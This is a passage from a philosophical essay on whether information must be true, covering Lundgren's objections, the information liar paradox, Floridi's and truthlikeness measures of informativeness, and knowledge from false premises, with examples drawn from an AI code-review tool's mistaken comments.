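Fetzer's account, as Søe describes it, makes information relative to a reader, in that something is information when it stands for something for someone. How much a person can get from a blood spot, a map or the Rosetta Stone then depends on what they already know and can do. Floridi draws the opposite conclusion from the Stone, because its hieroglyphs had meaning even when no one could read them. This disagreement is separate from the one about whether information must be true, since a person could combine either view of readers with either view of falsehoods.

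### Witnesses, forecasts and Newton

In Lundgren's cases, people judge that something is information before they judge whether it is true. Lundgren thinks a jury that hears two witnesses contradict each other would naturally say that both testimonies are information and one of them is false, not that it has to work out which testimony is information.

The reply to Fetzer also applies here, because a word can apply to a thing before anyone knows that it does. A museum can own two paintings that may be by Vermeer and spend years finding out which one is. In the meantime it can call them both "paintings", just as the jury can call what it hears "testimony". Lundgren's description may fit everyday speech better, but the defender's description is coherent, and the jury has the same work to do under either one.

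The weather forecast is harder for a defender of the veridicality thesis because the facts do not exist yet. Under the thesis, whether a forecast of partly sunny weather with three to five millimetres of rain tomorrow counts as information depends on tomorrow's weather. A defender might say that the forecast is truthful today as a report of what a model predicts from the data. Lundgren objects that "2 + 3 = 4" would then be truthful as a report of a confused person's beliefs. The objection is fair against anyone who uses this defence to count the forecast as information about the weather, but a listener may still learn something true about the model. Lundgren does not rely on predictions alone, because they also raise a problem going back to Aristotle about whether statements about the future are already true or false.

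Lundgren's third case is Newton's mechanics. Einstein showed that Newton's theory is not strictly true, so anyone who holds that information must be true seems committed to saying that Einstein showed it was not information. Floridi can partly avoid this, because he requires information only to be truthful, not strictly true. A flat map of the round earth distorts distances but may be truthful enough, and Newton's theory is truthful enough for building a bridge. Lundgren replies that the same theory would then be information for one task but not for another, which he finds "highly confusing".

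Lundgren holds that Newton's theory is always information, but that how informative it is depends on the application. On either view, an engineer has to know the application before relying on the theory. The advantage of Lundgren's view is that nobody has to reclassify the theory for each new problem.

He also cites a 2016 study by Emily Thorson, which found that negative political information continues to shape people's attitudes after it has been effectively discredited. Lundgren takes this to show that false information matters to anyone interested in how people form beliefs. A defender of the veridicality thesis can agree that it matters and still deny that it is information.

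### The information liar

Lundgren (2015), in *The information liar paradox*, raised a different kind of problem with the sentence:

*This is not semantic information.*

The sentence is well-formed and meaningful, so under Floridi's definition it is information if and only if it is true. The contradiction then follows in two steps:

1. If the sentence is true, it meets every condition and is information. But its content is that it is not information, so if it is true, it is not information.
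2. If the sentence is false, it fails the truth requirement and is not information. But that is exactly its content, so it is true, and a true sentence that meets the other conditions is information.

The sentence is therefore information if and only if it is not information. Alethic neutrality avoids this contradiction because it allows false sentences to be information. On this view, the sentence is information because it is meaningful, and its claim that it is not information is false.

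In his later paper, Lundgren examines four replies available to defenders of the truth requirement. One is that the sentence is a logical necessity, which some defenders already exclude from information. But a person can produce the same problem by writing, at the end of a paragraph, "The sentence written at the end of this paragraph is not semantic information". It is not logically necessary that this sentence appears there.

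A defender could instead call the sentence meaningless. But it seems as meaningful as "This sentence consists of seven words", which is understandable and false. Lundgren also constructs another sentence to defeat this response. That sentence states that it is either meaningful but not information, or meaningless. If a defender calls it meaningless, the second alternative is correct, so the sentence is true. The defender then has to accept that a meaningless sentence can be true. This is not a contradiction, but it fits badly with Floridi's definition, which applies the test of truth to data that are already meaningful.

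A defender of the veridicality thesis might say instead that a paradoxical sentence is useless for gaining knowledge, so the definition need not cover it. Lundgren answers that the sentence is paradoxical only if the thesis is true, and that paradoxes can be very useful. Russell's paradox, for example, showed that naive set theory was inconsistent.

The remaining option comes from the logician Alfred Tarski, who avoided similar paradoxes by restricting talk about the truth of a language's sentences to a separate, higher-level language. Tarski meant this for formal languages and doubted it could work for everyday speech. If defenders adopted it for "information", they could no longer state their thesis in the language it is about.

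Lundgren does not think the paradox settles the dispute. The paradox closely resembles the ancient liar paradox, "This sentence is false", and concepts that require truth tend to have the same problem. Knowledge is one example. If somebody knew that the sentence "Nobody knows that this sentence is true" was true, it would be true, and so nobody would know it, which is a contradiction. So nobody knows it. But that is what the sentence means, so it is true, and anyone who has followed the proof seems to know it. Hardly anyone concludes from this that people can know falsehoods, which is a good reason for caution about concluding from the similar paradox that information can be false.

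Lundgren faces a similar paradox. He wants to keep true information as a variety of information, and the sentence "This sentence is not veridical semantic information" creates a paradox for that variety. He treats it as a restatement of the liar paradox, to which any general solution would apply. A defender of the veridicality thesis can ask for the same treatment. Lundgren would answer that everyone agrees that his variety includes truth, whereas the defender is assuming what is in dispute. That answer affects who has the burden of proof, but it does not show that the defender's concept is less coherent than Lundgren's.

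Thomas Macaulay Ferguson argued in 2015 that both sides face a paradox. Theories that require information to be true, such as those of Dretske and Floridi, have trouble with sentences like the information liar. Carnap and Bar-Hillel's theory avoids this problem but assigns the most information to contradictions. Lundgren thinks a supporter of neutrality can respond by denying that all information is informative, so that a contradiction can be information without informing anyone. This response demands less than the other side's, which requires either restricting ordinary language or solving the liar paradox, and logicians have not agreed on a solution to that paradox.

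## How informative a false statement can be

In answering Ferguson, Lundgren distinguishes how informative a statement is from whether it is information. Philosophers have proposed several measures of informativeness that give very different scores to false statements.

### Counting the possibilities a statement rules out

Carnap and Bar-Hillel illustrate their theory with a census of a community of three people, here called Alex, Billie and Casey. The census records only whether each person is male or female and whether each is young or old. Six facts therefore describe the community completely. Each has two possible values, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible states. Floridi later used a world with the same structure, in which three objects each have or lack each of two properties.

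"Alex is young" rules out 32 of the 64 states and leaves 32 open. If all the states are equally likely, its probability is 1/2. Carnap and Bar-Hillel measure the amount of information in a statement *s* in two ways, where p(s) is its probability:

cont(s) = 1 − p(s)

inf(s) = −log₂ p(s)

When the states are equally likely, cont is the share of them that the statement rules out. The other measure, inf, is in bits, and each halving of the states left open adds one bit. "Alex is young" scores 0.5 on cont and 1 bit on inf. A complete description leaves one of the 64 states open, so it scores 63/64 (about 0.98) and 6 bits. "Alex is young or Billie is female" leaves 48 states open, so it scores 0.25 and about 0.4 bits.

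Carnap and Bar-Hillel kept both measures because each has an intuitive property that the other lacks. Every independent fact adds one bit to inf, but adds only half as much to cont as the fact before it (1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8). However, cont never scores two statements together higher than the sum of their separate scores, whereas inf sometimes does. Suppose one clue narrows 64 suspects to 32, and another narrows them to a different 32, with only one suspect in both groups. Each clue carries 1 bit, but together they identify the culprit and carry 6.

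Treating all the states as equally likely is a simplification. Carnap and Bar-Hillel point out that nobody who reasoned this way could learn from experience, because finding that Alex and Billie are young would not make it more likely that Casey is young.

Neither measure depends on which state is actual. Suppose Alex is male and young, Billie is female and young, and Casey is female and old. A description that gets all six facts right scores 63/64 and 6 bits, and so does one that gets all six wrong. The scores measure how much a statement claims, which an engineer can judge roughly from the wording. "The function crashes on empty input because of line 40" claims more than "there may be a problem in this function". It is also less probable before anyone looks at the code, because it can be wrong in more ways.

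A contradiction claims the most. "Alex is young and Alex is old" rules out every state, so its probability is 0, its cont is 1 and its inf is infinite. This result is called the Bar-Hillel–Carnap paradox. Carnap and Bar-Hillel replied that such a sentence "asserts too much; it is too informative to be true". Their reply is reasonable if the scores measure how much a sentence claims, but not if they measure how much a reader learns, since a reader told that Alex is both young and old still doesn't know Alex's age.

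### Distance from the facts

Some theorists dealt with the paradox by excluding contradictions or giving them a score of zero. In *Outline of a Theory of Strongly Semantic Information* (2004), Floridi argued that the paradox has a deeper cause, which is that the theory measures information without regard to truth. He proposed measuring how far a statement is from the actual situation.

Floridi imagines a library with nine people in it. A count of ten and a count of fifty are both wrong, but ten is much closer. It is true to say that somebody is there and also true to say that nine or ten people are, but "nine or ten" is more precise. A statement can therefore miss the exact truth by being wrong or by being vague, and Floridi has a formula for each:

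- For a false statement, the distance is the number of errors divided by the number of simple claims in the statement. Floridi puts a minus sign in front to mark it as false.
- For a true statement, the distance is the number of states it leaves open divided by the number of possible states.

He sets the distance at 0 for a completely accurate and precise statement, 1 for a tautology and −1 for a contradiction. The score is then:

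informativeness = 1 − distance²

A complete description of the census that is wrong only about Casey's age gets one of its six claims wrong. Its distance is 1/6, ignoring the sign, so it scores 1 − 1/36, or about 0.97. "Alex is young" is true but leaves 32 of the 64 states open, so its distance is 1/2 and it scores 0.75. The false description is therefore more informative than the true statement. *Engineering Semantic Communication* (Wheeler and Natarajan, 2022), a survey for communications engineers, compares a description that has one error in six to a tautology, which scores 0, and finds that the formula matches intuition.

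Contradictions also score 0, which removes the paradox. Floridi still uses cont, but to measure how much data a message contains rather than how much information.

The score of 0.97 is so high largely because the distance is squared. Floridi wanted the first error in a statement to lower the score more than later ones, but squaring has the opposite effect. In a six-fact description, the first error lowers the score by about 0.03 and the sixth by about 0.31. Without the square, the description with one error would score 0.83 and the single true fact 0.5. The false description would still score higher, but it would no longer be close to the maximum.

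A more practical limit is that only someone who knows the facts can calculate the distance. Floridi accepts this and says his theory assumes "localised omniscience" about the situation. An engineer who could score a code-review comment this way would already know enough not to need it.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, exactly 200 people will attend an event. The caterer might hear that 201 people will attend, which is false, or that between 100 and 200 will, which is true. According to the entry, the false statement is more informative on any natural understanding of the word. A caterer who believes it will prepare one meal too many, while a caterer who hears the range might prepare 150 and leave 50 people hungry.

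The example is persuasive partly because the reader, unlike the caterer, knows the right answer. To the caterer, "301" would have sounded just as precise as "201", but it would have wasted 101 meals. The range also has an advantage, since a caterer who trusts it and prepares 200 meals is certain to have enough. And although "201" is close to the truth, some of its consequences are false, such as that the number of guests is odd. Floridi recognizes this problem and says that someone who prefers a false statement to a vague truth isn't committed to everything that follows from it.

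### Truthlikeness

Philosophers of science had already tried to measure closeness to the truth, which they call truthlikeness or verisimilitude. Karl Popper's definition had logical problems, and Cevolani (2011), in *Verisimilitude and Strongly Semantic Information*, lists scholars who developed replacements, including Pavel Tichý, Graham Oddie and Ilkka Niiniluoto. Martin Frické applied the idea to information in 1997, as did Cevolani and Simon D'Alfonso in 2011. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a false claim may carry information on such accounts, and on Frické's it sometimes carries more than its true negation. For example, "There will be 201 guests" is closer to the truth than "there will not be 201 guests", which is true but rules out only one number.

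D'Alfonso (2011), in *On Quantifying Semantic Information*, works through a measure due to Tichý and Oddie with a forecast about whether the weather will be hot, rainy and windy. Suppose that it will be all three. The calculation has three steps:

1. List every state in which the statement would be true.
2. For each of these states, find the share of the three facts that differ from the actual weather.
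3. Average these shares, and subtract the result from 1.

"Not hot, but rainy and windy" describes a single state and is wrong about one of three conditions, so it scores about 0.67. "Hot or windy" is true, but it would also be true in five states other than the actual one, and it scores only 0.61. As with Floridi's formula, a false statement can score higher than a true one.

The score is the share of facts a reader will get right on average if they believe the statement and pick at random among the states it leaves open. The table shows this measure and the earlier ones applied to the census.

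| Statement | States left open | cont | inf (bits) | Floridi's score | Truthlikeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete description, all six facts right | 1 | 0.98 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Complete description, one fact wrong | 1 | 0.98 | 6 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Complete description, three facts wrong | 1 | 0.98 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Complete description, all six facts wrong | 1 | 0.98 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| "Alex is young" (true) | 32 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
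| "Alex is old" (false) | 32 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.42 |
| "Alex is young or old" (tautology) | 64 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "Alex is young and old" (contradiction) | 0 | 1 | infinite | 0 | undefined |

On Floridi's formula, a complete description with three errors scores 0.75, the same as the true statement "Alex is young". D'Alfonso objects to a similar tie and thinks the true statement should score higher. The objection is strong because someone who filled in the census by tossing a coin would get three facts wrong on average. Truthlikeness gives the half-wrong description 0.5, the same as a tautology.

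A score of 0.5 for tautologies makes sense as a starting point, although D'Alfonso is uneasy with it and suggests setting it to 0 by rule. A reader who knows nothing and guesses will get half the facts right, so a statement that scores above 0.5 improves on guessing, while one that scores below it, such as "Alex is old", leaves a reader who believes it worse off than before.

The measure also sometimes scores a true statement lower than a weaker one that it implies, although the stronger statement should score at least as high. D'Alfonso found 2,187 pairs of true statements about the weather in which one implies the other, and in 366 of them the stronger statement scored lower. For example, "either hot and not rainy, or windy" scores 0.60, while the weaker "hot or windy" scores 0.61. The stronger statement rules out a state with only one error, which leaves states that are further from the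 truth on average. Niiniluoto's measure avoids this problem because it also depends on how close the closest open state is to the truth.

Truthlikeness does not by itself favour alethic neutrality. D'Alfonso accepts the veridicality thesis and treats a false statement as having an informative part and a misinformative part. A forecast that gets one of its three claims wrong scores 0.67 for information and 0.33 for misinformation.

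### Objections to measuring by distance

Coghill (2025), in *Towards a Measure Theory of Semantic Information*, accepts Floridi's aims but argues that his formula fails to remove the paradox. In "Alex is young and Alex is old", one of the two claims is true, so counting errors gives a distance of 1/2 and a score of 0.75, not 0. Floridi could reply that he assigns contradictions a distance of −1 directly, without counting errors, but he is then stipulating the score of 0 rather than deriving it from the theory.

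Coghill's other example is harder to answer. Floridi requires any falsehood that could have been true to be closer to the facts than a contradiction is. A description that gets all six facts wrong could have been true, but its distance is −1, the same as a contradiction's.

Coghill proposes a different measure, in which informativeness, misinformation and lack of information add up to 1. Contradictions and tautologies score 0, but the true description of a situation and its negation both score 1. He explains this with the puzzle of two guards at two doors. One door hides a million dollars and the other hides death. One guard always lies and the other always tells the truth. A visitor who knows which guard is the liar can learn which door to open by asking either of them.

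In this puzzle, the visitor learns as much from a lie as from the truth, but only if they know it is a lie. An engineer reading a code-review comment doesn't know whether to believe it or believe the opposite. Even an engineer who knows the comment is false learns much less from it when there are more than two possibilities. If "line 52 leaks memory" is false, the engineer knows that line 52 doesn't leak, but not whether another line does.

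D'Alfonso questions whether every contradiction should score 0. Suppose a database holds 100 true entries and someone adds the denial of one of them. The database now contradicts itself, but it still holds a lot of information. D'Alfonso therefore extends the truthlikeness measure with a logic in which a statement can be both true and false, so that contradictions can receive different scores. This fits ordinary practice, since people don't usually throw away a long report just because it contradicts itself in one place.

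De Medeiros objects to combining Floridi's formula with the veridicality thesis. The formula gives false statements positive scores, but under the thesis they are not information. Nothing in the formula marks where information stops, so de Medeiros calls the thesis an override from outside. Floridi can avoid inconsistency by saying that the formula measures only informativeness, but then the formula doesn't support the thesis.

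De Medeiros also objects that there may be no definite situation to measure from. "The present King of France is bald" is false on a standard analysis because France has no king, but it is unclear which facts would show how far from the truth it is. The code-review comment "the leak at line 52 gets worse over time" raises the same difficulty when there is no leak.

De Medeiros suggests grading statements by how adequate they are for a purpose, but only as a direction for future work. In the catering example, if the venue has a legal limit of 200 people, "201 guests" is good enough for the caterer but would lead a safety officer to stop an event that is within the limit.

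There is a related problem for truthlikeness, which de Medeiros traces to papers that David Miller and Tichý published in 1974. The score can depend on the language in which someone describes the facts. In the weather example, "not hot, but rainy and windy" has one error and "not hot, not rainy and not windy" has three. But the same weather can be described by answering three other questions:

- Is it hot?
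- Are "hot" and "rainy" both true or both false?
- Are "hot" and "windy" both true or both false?

The correct answer to each is yes. The forecast that had one error now gets all three wrong, and the forecast that had three errors gets only the first one wrong.

These questions are artificial, but logic alone gives no reason to prefer the original ones. In practice, the reason comes from the reader's task. D'Alfonso allows some facts to count for more than others, for instance because the reader can do more with them. The true claim that the function crashes is the most important part of Output A for an engineer deciding whether to release the function, while the false claim about line 40 matters more to an engineer who has to repair it, so no single number measures how informative Output A is for both of them.

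### Being information and being informative

Lundgren thinks the paradox needs no new formula, because a contradiction can be information without informing anyone. On his view, information need not be true, but its truth matters to whether it is informative, so he keeps true information as a variety of information.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets Floridi as saying that only truths are information, but that falsehoods can still be informative. The false statement "There will be 201 guests" would then be informative without being information. Lundgren holds almost the opposite view, that the statement is information and its falsity counts against its being informative.

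Lundgren deliberately leaves open how informative a false statement can be. If only true statements can inform, the caterer learns nothing from the false statement "201 guests", which is hard to believe. But he also says that false information is generally less informative than true information, and that how informative Newton's theories are depends on the application. This suggests that informativeness is a matter of degree. If so, Lundgren could use a truthlikeness measure and agree with Floridi about how informative most statements are, though they would still disagree about which ones to call information.

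On both views, a detailed falsehood can leave a reader with more true beliefs than a vague truth. A reader who knows nothing about the census and guesses gets three of the six facts right on average. Believing "Alex is young" raises the average to three and a half, and believing the complete description with one error raises it to five.

The gain also depends on what the reader already believes. D'Alfonso's *A Note On Niiniluoto’s Min-Sum Truthlikeness Measure* describes work on "agent-relative informativeness", which takes into account both what a person already believes and what they do with a new statement if they accept it. A reader who already had all six facts right would get one wrong by accepting the description with one error. Output A may help an engineer who didn't know that the function crashes, but it would harm one who had already traced the crash to line 43 and changed their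 mind because of the output.

On both views, a reader can also learn very little from finding out that a detailed statement is false. If a reader learns only that a complete description of the census is wrong somewhere, they rule out one of 64 states, which gives them about 0.02 bits. Learning that the same description is right would give them 6 bits. The reader can learn more by checking the facts one at a time, because each check settles one fact whether or not the description had it right. An engineer who does this with Output A keeps the true claim about the crash and knows to look for another cause.

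## Whether a false premise can lead to knowledge

An engineer who checks each claim in Output A gains knowledge from the checks. But people often draw conclusions from a false statement without checking it, and some philosophers think they can gain knowledge that way too. Dretske argues that information must be true because it yields knowledge, and nobody can know a falsehood. If these philosophers are right, his argument has a gap, since someone might come to know a truth by reasoning from a falsehood.

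### The miscounted audience

The best-known example is in Ted Warfield's *Knowledge from Falsehood* (2005). A speaker counts the people at his talk with some care, gets 53, and concludes that his 100 handouts are enough. Only 52 people are there. One of them changed seats during the count, and he counted that person twice. His premise is false, but he seems to know that he has enough handouts. If he doesn't know this, people know much less than they think, because they constantly rely on slightly inexact counts, measurements and clocks.

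The example conflicts with counter-closure, the principle that if someone knows a conclusion solely because they competently inferred it from a premise, they must also know the premise. The principle is attractive because inference seems to pass knowledge along rather than create it.

Peter Klein developed similar examples in *Useful False Beliefs* (2008). In one, a man correctly concludes that he has an appointment on Monday because his secretary told him so, but he misremembers which day she told him. In another, a girl's parents tell her that Santa will put presents under the tree, and she infers that there will be presents on Christmas morning. Klein thinks she knows this. De Almeida and Fett (2019), reviewing Federico Luzzi's book *Knowledge from Non-Knowledge*, credit Klein with starting the debate, since he presented his theory in a talk in 1999. Elgin's *Epistemically Useful Falsehoods*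 (2019) summarizes the theory as holding that a conclusion is justified if the person's reasoning is close enough to reasoning that contains only truths. Klein still regards the falsehood as a defect, though not a fatal one.

### Whether a nearby truth does the work

Critics reply that the knowledge in these examples is based on a truth close to the false premise. In *Knowledge Despite Falsehood*, Montminy (2014) discusses another of Warfield's cases. Someone looks at their watch at 2:57 p.m., believes it is exactly 2:58, and concludes that they aren't late for a 7 p.m. meeting. Montminy argues that this person also believes, at least in the sense that they would agree if asked, that it is within 15 minutes of 3 p.m. This belief is true and is enough to support the conclusion. Similarly, the speaker believes there are about 53 people in the room. Both have knowledge despite a falsehood, not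 from one, because they would still know their conclusions without the false belief.

Defenders of Warfield answer that the speaker believes "about 53" only because he believes "53", so his belief in the nearby truth itself comes from a falsehood. A critic can reply that both beliefs come from the count. But Baggio, in *Knowledge from Falsehoods Reconsidered*, repeats a harder question from Luzzi. If 53 people had been present, the speaker would apparently have reasoned from the exact number, so why should an error he hasn't noticed make him reason from an approximate one?

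Branden Fitelson tried to strengthen Warfield's case in 2010. *Defeating Luzzi's dilemma* describes his idea as a case in which the premise would not have been a proper basis for knowledge if it had been true. Suppose, for instance, that a 53rd person would have distracted the speaker so badly that he guessed the total. His belief that there were 53 people would then have been true, but only a guess. So the speaker can be better placed with the false belief than with the true one. Fitelson's idea doesn't defeat Montminy's reply, because the speaker's careful count still supports "about 53".

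Hofmann and Kohl (2025), in *No Knowledge from Falsehood but from Reflective Knowledge*, doubt that people always have these approximate beliefs or rely on them. They propose that the speaker reasons from two truths about his own method:

1. The result of my count is 53.
2. My counts in rooms like this are off by no more than about five.

It follows that there are at most about 58 people, so 100 handouts are enough. The first premise is true even though there are 52 people, because it describes the count, not the audience. The speaker may believe there are exactly 53 people, but the argument doesn't depend on that belief. The same reasoning works with a counting machine, provided the speaker knows how accurate the machine is.

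This account explains the knowledge without a false premise, but Hofmann and Kohl accept that it requires the speaker to know the margin of error in order to know the conclusion. That is a lot to require, because someone who has never thought about how often they miscount still seems to know that a room with about fifty people in it holds fewer than a hundred.

Dretske could accept Warfield's verdict without giving up his theory, which allows a signal to carry information that differs from what it means. If a count of 53 guarantees that fewer than 100 people are present, then the count carries that information, and the speaker's conclusion can be knowledge. The speaker never receives the information that there are 53 people, since that is false. Warfield's example is therefore a problem for the claim that knowledge can rest only on true premises, but not for the claim that information must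 be true.

Philosophers still disagree about whether a false premise can lead to knowledge. In the chapter "Inferential Knowledge from Falsehood," Luzzi (2019) defends Warfield's examples against Montminy and another critic, Ian Schnee. In the book as a whole, Luzzi argues that philosophers lose little by giving up the requirement that premises be known. De Almeida and Fett admire the argument but note that Luzzi offers no complete theory of which falsehoods yield knowledge and which prevent it. *Illuminating Errors* (Routledge, 2023), edited by Schnee and Rodrigo Borges, includes Fred Adams's "No Knowledge From Falsity" and an essay in which John Turri tries to explain why knowledge from falsehood is possible.

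### Why entailing a truth is not enough

Every false statement entails some true ones, because any statement *p* entails "*p* or *q*" for any *q*. For example, the false statement "line 52 leaks memory" entails "line 52 leaks memory or Paris is in France", which is true whatever the code does.

In 1963, Edmund Gettier used an inference from a false premise to show that a person can have a justified true belief without knowledge. Smith has good evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones doesn't own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. *Knowledge from Error and Anti-Risk Virtue Epistemology* (Pritchard, 2023) gives a less artificial example. A detective has strong evidence that Jones is the murderer. Jones has blood type O, so the detective infers that the murderer does too. The murderer is somebody else who also has type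 O. The detective's conclusion is true only by coincidence, so he doesn't know it.

An engineer could make the same mistake with Output B. Suppose they infer from "line 52 leaks memory" that the program leaks memory somewhere, and it does, but only on a different line that the tool never flagged. Their conclusion is true, but they would have reached it even if the program had no leaks.

Klein and others distinguish the speaker from the detective by asking what would happen if each learned that his premise was false. The speaker would still have good reason to think he had enough handouts if he learned that he had counted someone twice, but the detective would have no reason left to believe anything about the murderer's blood if he learned that Jones was innocent.

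Baggio thinks this test, as its defenders explain it, has a problem with "or" statements. The defenders assume that a reason to believe a statement is also a reason to believe whatever follows from it. So a person with a reason to believe that it is exactly 2:58 also has a reason to believe "it is exactly 2:58 or all my estimates are unreliable". When they learn that it isn't exactly 2:58, they can conclude that all their estimates are unreliable, which undermines their belief that it is about 2:58. Defenders could reply that the person loses their reason for the "or" statement when they lose their reason for its first half, but Baggio points out that this reply depends on a principle much like counter-closure, which Klein's side rejects. Baggio also rejects counter-closure, but would count only conclusions a person could reach by a reliable method available to them.

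### When the conclusion is not lucky

Pritchard explains the difference between the speaker and the detective through safety. A belief is safe if the way in which the person formed it could not easily have produced a false belief. The speaker might have miscounted by a few people in either direction, and his conclusion would still have been true. The condition can be written as a simple inequality. If he counts *n* people, could easily be wrong by as many as *e*, and has *T* handouts, his conclusion is safe when

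n + e ≤ T.

Adding Hofmann and Kohl's margin of five to the count of 53 gives 58, well under the 100 handouts. Pritchard compares this with a speaker who counts 99 people when 98 are present. That speaker is also wrong by only one and has enough handouts, but adding five to his count gives 104, which is more than 100. A slightly different mistake would have left him short, so he doesn't know that he has enough.

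Risto Hilpinen described a similar case in 1988, in which a mother's thermometer shows 40°C when her son's temperature is 39.2°C. She can know that he has a fever, meaning a temperature above 37°C. If the thermometer showed 37.7°C with the same error, his temperature would be 36.9°C and he would have no fever. How much an error matters therefore depends on the conclusion as well as the error's size.

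The error need not be numerical. In another of Pritchard's examples, a television viewer sees a headline saying that the president is speaking in Utah and infers that he isn't at that morning's NATO talks in Brussels. The headline is false because the president is at a rally on the state border, on a platform just inside Nevada, but he could not easily have been in Brussels.

Safety is not enough for knowledge. Pritchard imagines a worker who reads an oven's temperature from a broken thermometer that gives random numbers, and records the ten-degree range in which each number falls. Someone who needs the records to be correct secretly adjusts the oven to match each reading. The worker's conclusions are always true, and he could not easily go wrong, but he doesn't know the temperature, because the helper deserves the credit for his success. Pritchard therefore requires that the conclusion be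 safe largely because of the person's own abilities, such as counting carefully and noticing that 53 is far below 100.

Zhao (2021) argues in *Knowledge from Falsehood, Ignorance of Necessary Truths, and Safety* that safety faces a dilemma. If safety depends only on the belief in the conclusion, then a person who decides by tossing a coin that 2 + 2 = 4 has a safe belief, because that belief could never be false. Pritchard avoids this result by also considering other beliefs that the same method could have produced, such as that 2 + 2 = 5. But Zhao argues that once other beliefs count, the account can no longer explain knowledge from falsehood. In Warfield's example, for instance, the speaker's count has just produced a false belief about the size of the audience. Pritchard could reply that the relevant method is the whole inference about handouts, but he would need a principled reason for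 defining the method that way.

Whichever theory is right, the examples work only if the errors are limited. Floridi observes that people usually assume that a source aims at the truth, so that its mistakes are accidental and small. The speaker can reasonably assume this about his own counting. An engineer who reads Output A might likewise infer, correctly, that the cause of the crash is within ten lines of line 40. The engineer could know this if the crash is real and the tool rarely misplaces a cause by more than that. Output B's error is different because the leak it reports doesn't exist, so allowing a margin around line 52 would not correct the report.

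### Idealized models

Scientists also reason from statements they know to be false. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P and volume V of a gas to the amount of gas n and its temperature T, where R is a constant. Physicists derive it by treating molecules as points that take up no space and don't attract one another. No real gas is like this, but at room temperature and ordinary pressure the law predicts the volume of carbon dioxide to within about one percent. The law also helps explain why heating a sealed container raises the pressure inside, since faster molecules strike the walls harder and more often.

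Elgin, in *True Enough* (2004), calls such models "felicitous falsehoods". In her view, they aid understanding because they exemplify features they share with the facts. The ideal gas, for example, shares with real gases the link between temperature and the motion of molecules. Evidence still bears on these models, because scientists can test the consequences of theories that contain them.

Jonathan Kvanvig argued in 2003 that understanding requires truth, at least in the beliefs that are central to the subject. Someone who holds this view can say that the chemist's understanding consists of truths about how real gases behave, and that the model is only a means of reaching them. Hofmann and Kohl suggest how this could work. They think a properly interpreted model places a quantity within a range instead of giving it an exact value, and so need not be false. Classical mechanics, for example,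 can describe slow objects accurately if extreme precision isn't needed. The user needs background knowledge to choose the range.

This accounts well for predictions, but a list of ranges wouldn't explain why the pressure rises. Elgin's view handles the explanation better, because the simplified picture of moving molecules is part of it.

Even if Elgin is right, the ideal gas law differs from an unnoticed error. Pritchard (2017) counts a falsehood as an epistemically useful false belief only if the person genuinely believes it, and a chemist doesn't believe that molecules take up no space. The chemist also knows that the law becomes unreliable at high pressure. An engineer who has just read Output A doesn't know that it is false or where it would mislead them.

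### Premise, pointer and evidence about the source

On Warfield's account, the speaker uses "there are 53 people" as a premise. An engineer also uses Output A as a premise if they infer from it, without looking at the code, that the cause of the crash is near line 40. If they instead open the file at line 40, read on and find the fault at line 43, they have used Output A as a pointer. They know about the fault because they inspected the code, and "please look around line 40" would have led them to it equally well.

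A 2005 exchange on the website AskPhilosophers contains a similar example, in which a researcher gathers data because of a false belief about curing the common cold. The data lead to knowledge that the researcher would not have gained without the false belief, but the belief is not part of the justification for that knowledge. Pritchard says much the same about the detective, who could come to know the murderer's blood type if he later found independent evidence.

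A false comment can also be evidence about its source, as Output B is once the engineer has found no leak at line 52. Before checking a new comment, the engineer can consult the tool's record on comments of that kind. Hofmann and Kohl's version of the handout case has this structure, because the speaker reasons from the result of his count and how accurately he counts.

Warfield's and Klein's examples are meant to show that a false premise can lead to knowledge, and they are most convincing where the conclusion leaves ample room for error. They offer little support for relying on an AI tool's comment when nobody knows how wrong it might be. The other two uses don't require the comment to be close to the truth. In one, the engineer learns from the code, and in the other, from the tool's record. A defender of the veridicality thesis can accept both, because neither requires the engineer to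 treat a false comment as information about the code.

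## What a known error rate changes

An engineer who treats an AI tool's comments as evidence needs to know how often comments of that kind are wrong. They can then use information theory to calculate how much information each comment provides. This amount can be negative, because a false comment can move the engineer further from the truth. But if the engineer knows the tool's error rates and applies them correctly, the average over many comments is never negative.

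### The gain from one message

Suppose a reader gives each possible state of the world a probability, and a message changes those probabilities. The gain from the message, in bits, is

gain = log₂ (probability of the actual state after the message / probability before it).

The reader gains 1 bit if the message doubles the probability they assign to the actual state, and loses 1 bit if it halves that probability. Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measures depend only on how much a statement rules out, but this gain also depends on which state is actual.

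Mutual information is the average gain over every combination of state and message, weighted by how often each combination occurs. Finn and Lizier (2018), in *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices*, call a message "misinformative" about a state when it lowers the probability of the state that is actual. They note that a source can be misinformative in a particular instance but never on average.

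A true message can be misinformative in this sense. Suppose an engineer learns that a colleague rewrote a file in a hurry, and so thinks a defect more likely. If the file is sound, the message has a negative gain. A false message can also have a positive gain. Output A names the wrong line, but it raises the probability that the function crashes, and the function does crash.

The same measure appears in the theory of signalling, which studies senders who observe the state of the world and receivers who see only the signal. *The flow of information in signaling games*, by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, defines both the quantity of information in a signal and the signal's content. In a 2010 book, Skyrms calls a signal misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of any other state.

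Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, reject the second half of that definition. They imagine a street performer who hides a ball under one of three cups. A player lifts the third cup and finds nothing, so the probability that the ball is under each of the other two rises from 1/3 to 1/2. One of those two cups is empty, so the probability of a false state has gone up, but the player has clearly learned something. The formula supports their view, since it gives the player a gain of log₂(3/2), or about 0.58 bits.

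Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating signal of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. When the mimicry began, the signal made a *Photinus* female seem much more likely than a predator. Once the males' responses reflect how often each kind of female signals, the signal raises the probability of both in the same proportion and rules out only the possibility that neither is nearby. Fallis and Lewis accept the surprising consequence that the signal then no longer misleads, even when a predator sends it. Knowing the error rate doesn't always stop a message from misleading. If there are only two possible states, a message that raises the probability of the wrong one must lower the probability of the right one.

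### A tool that flags defective files

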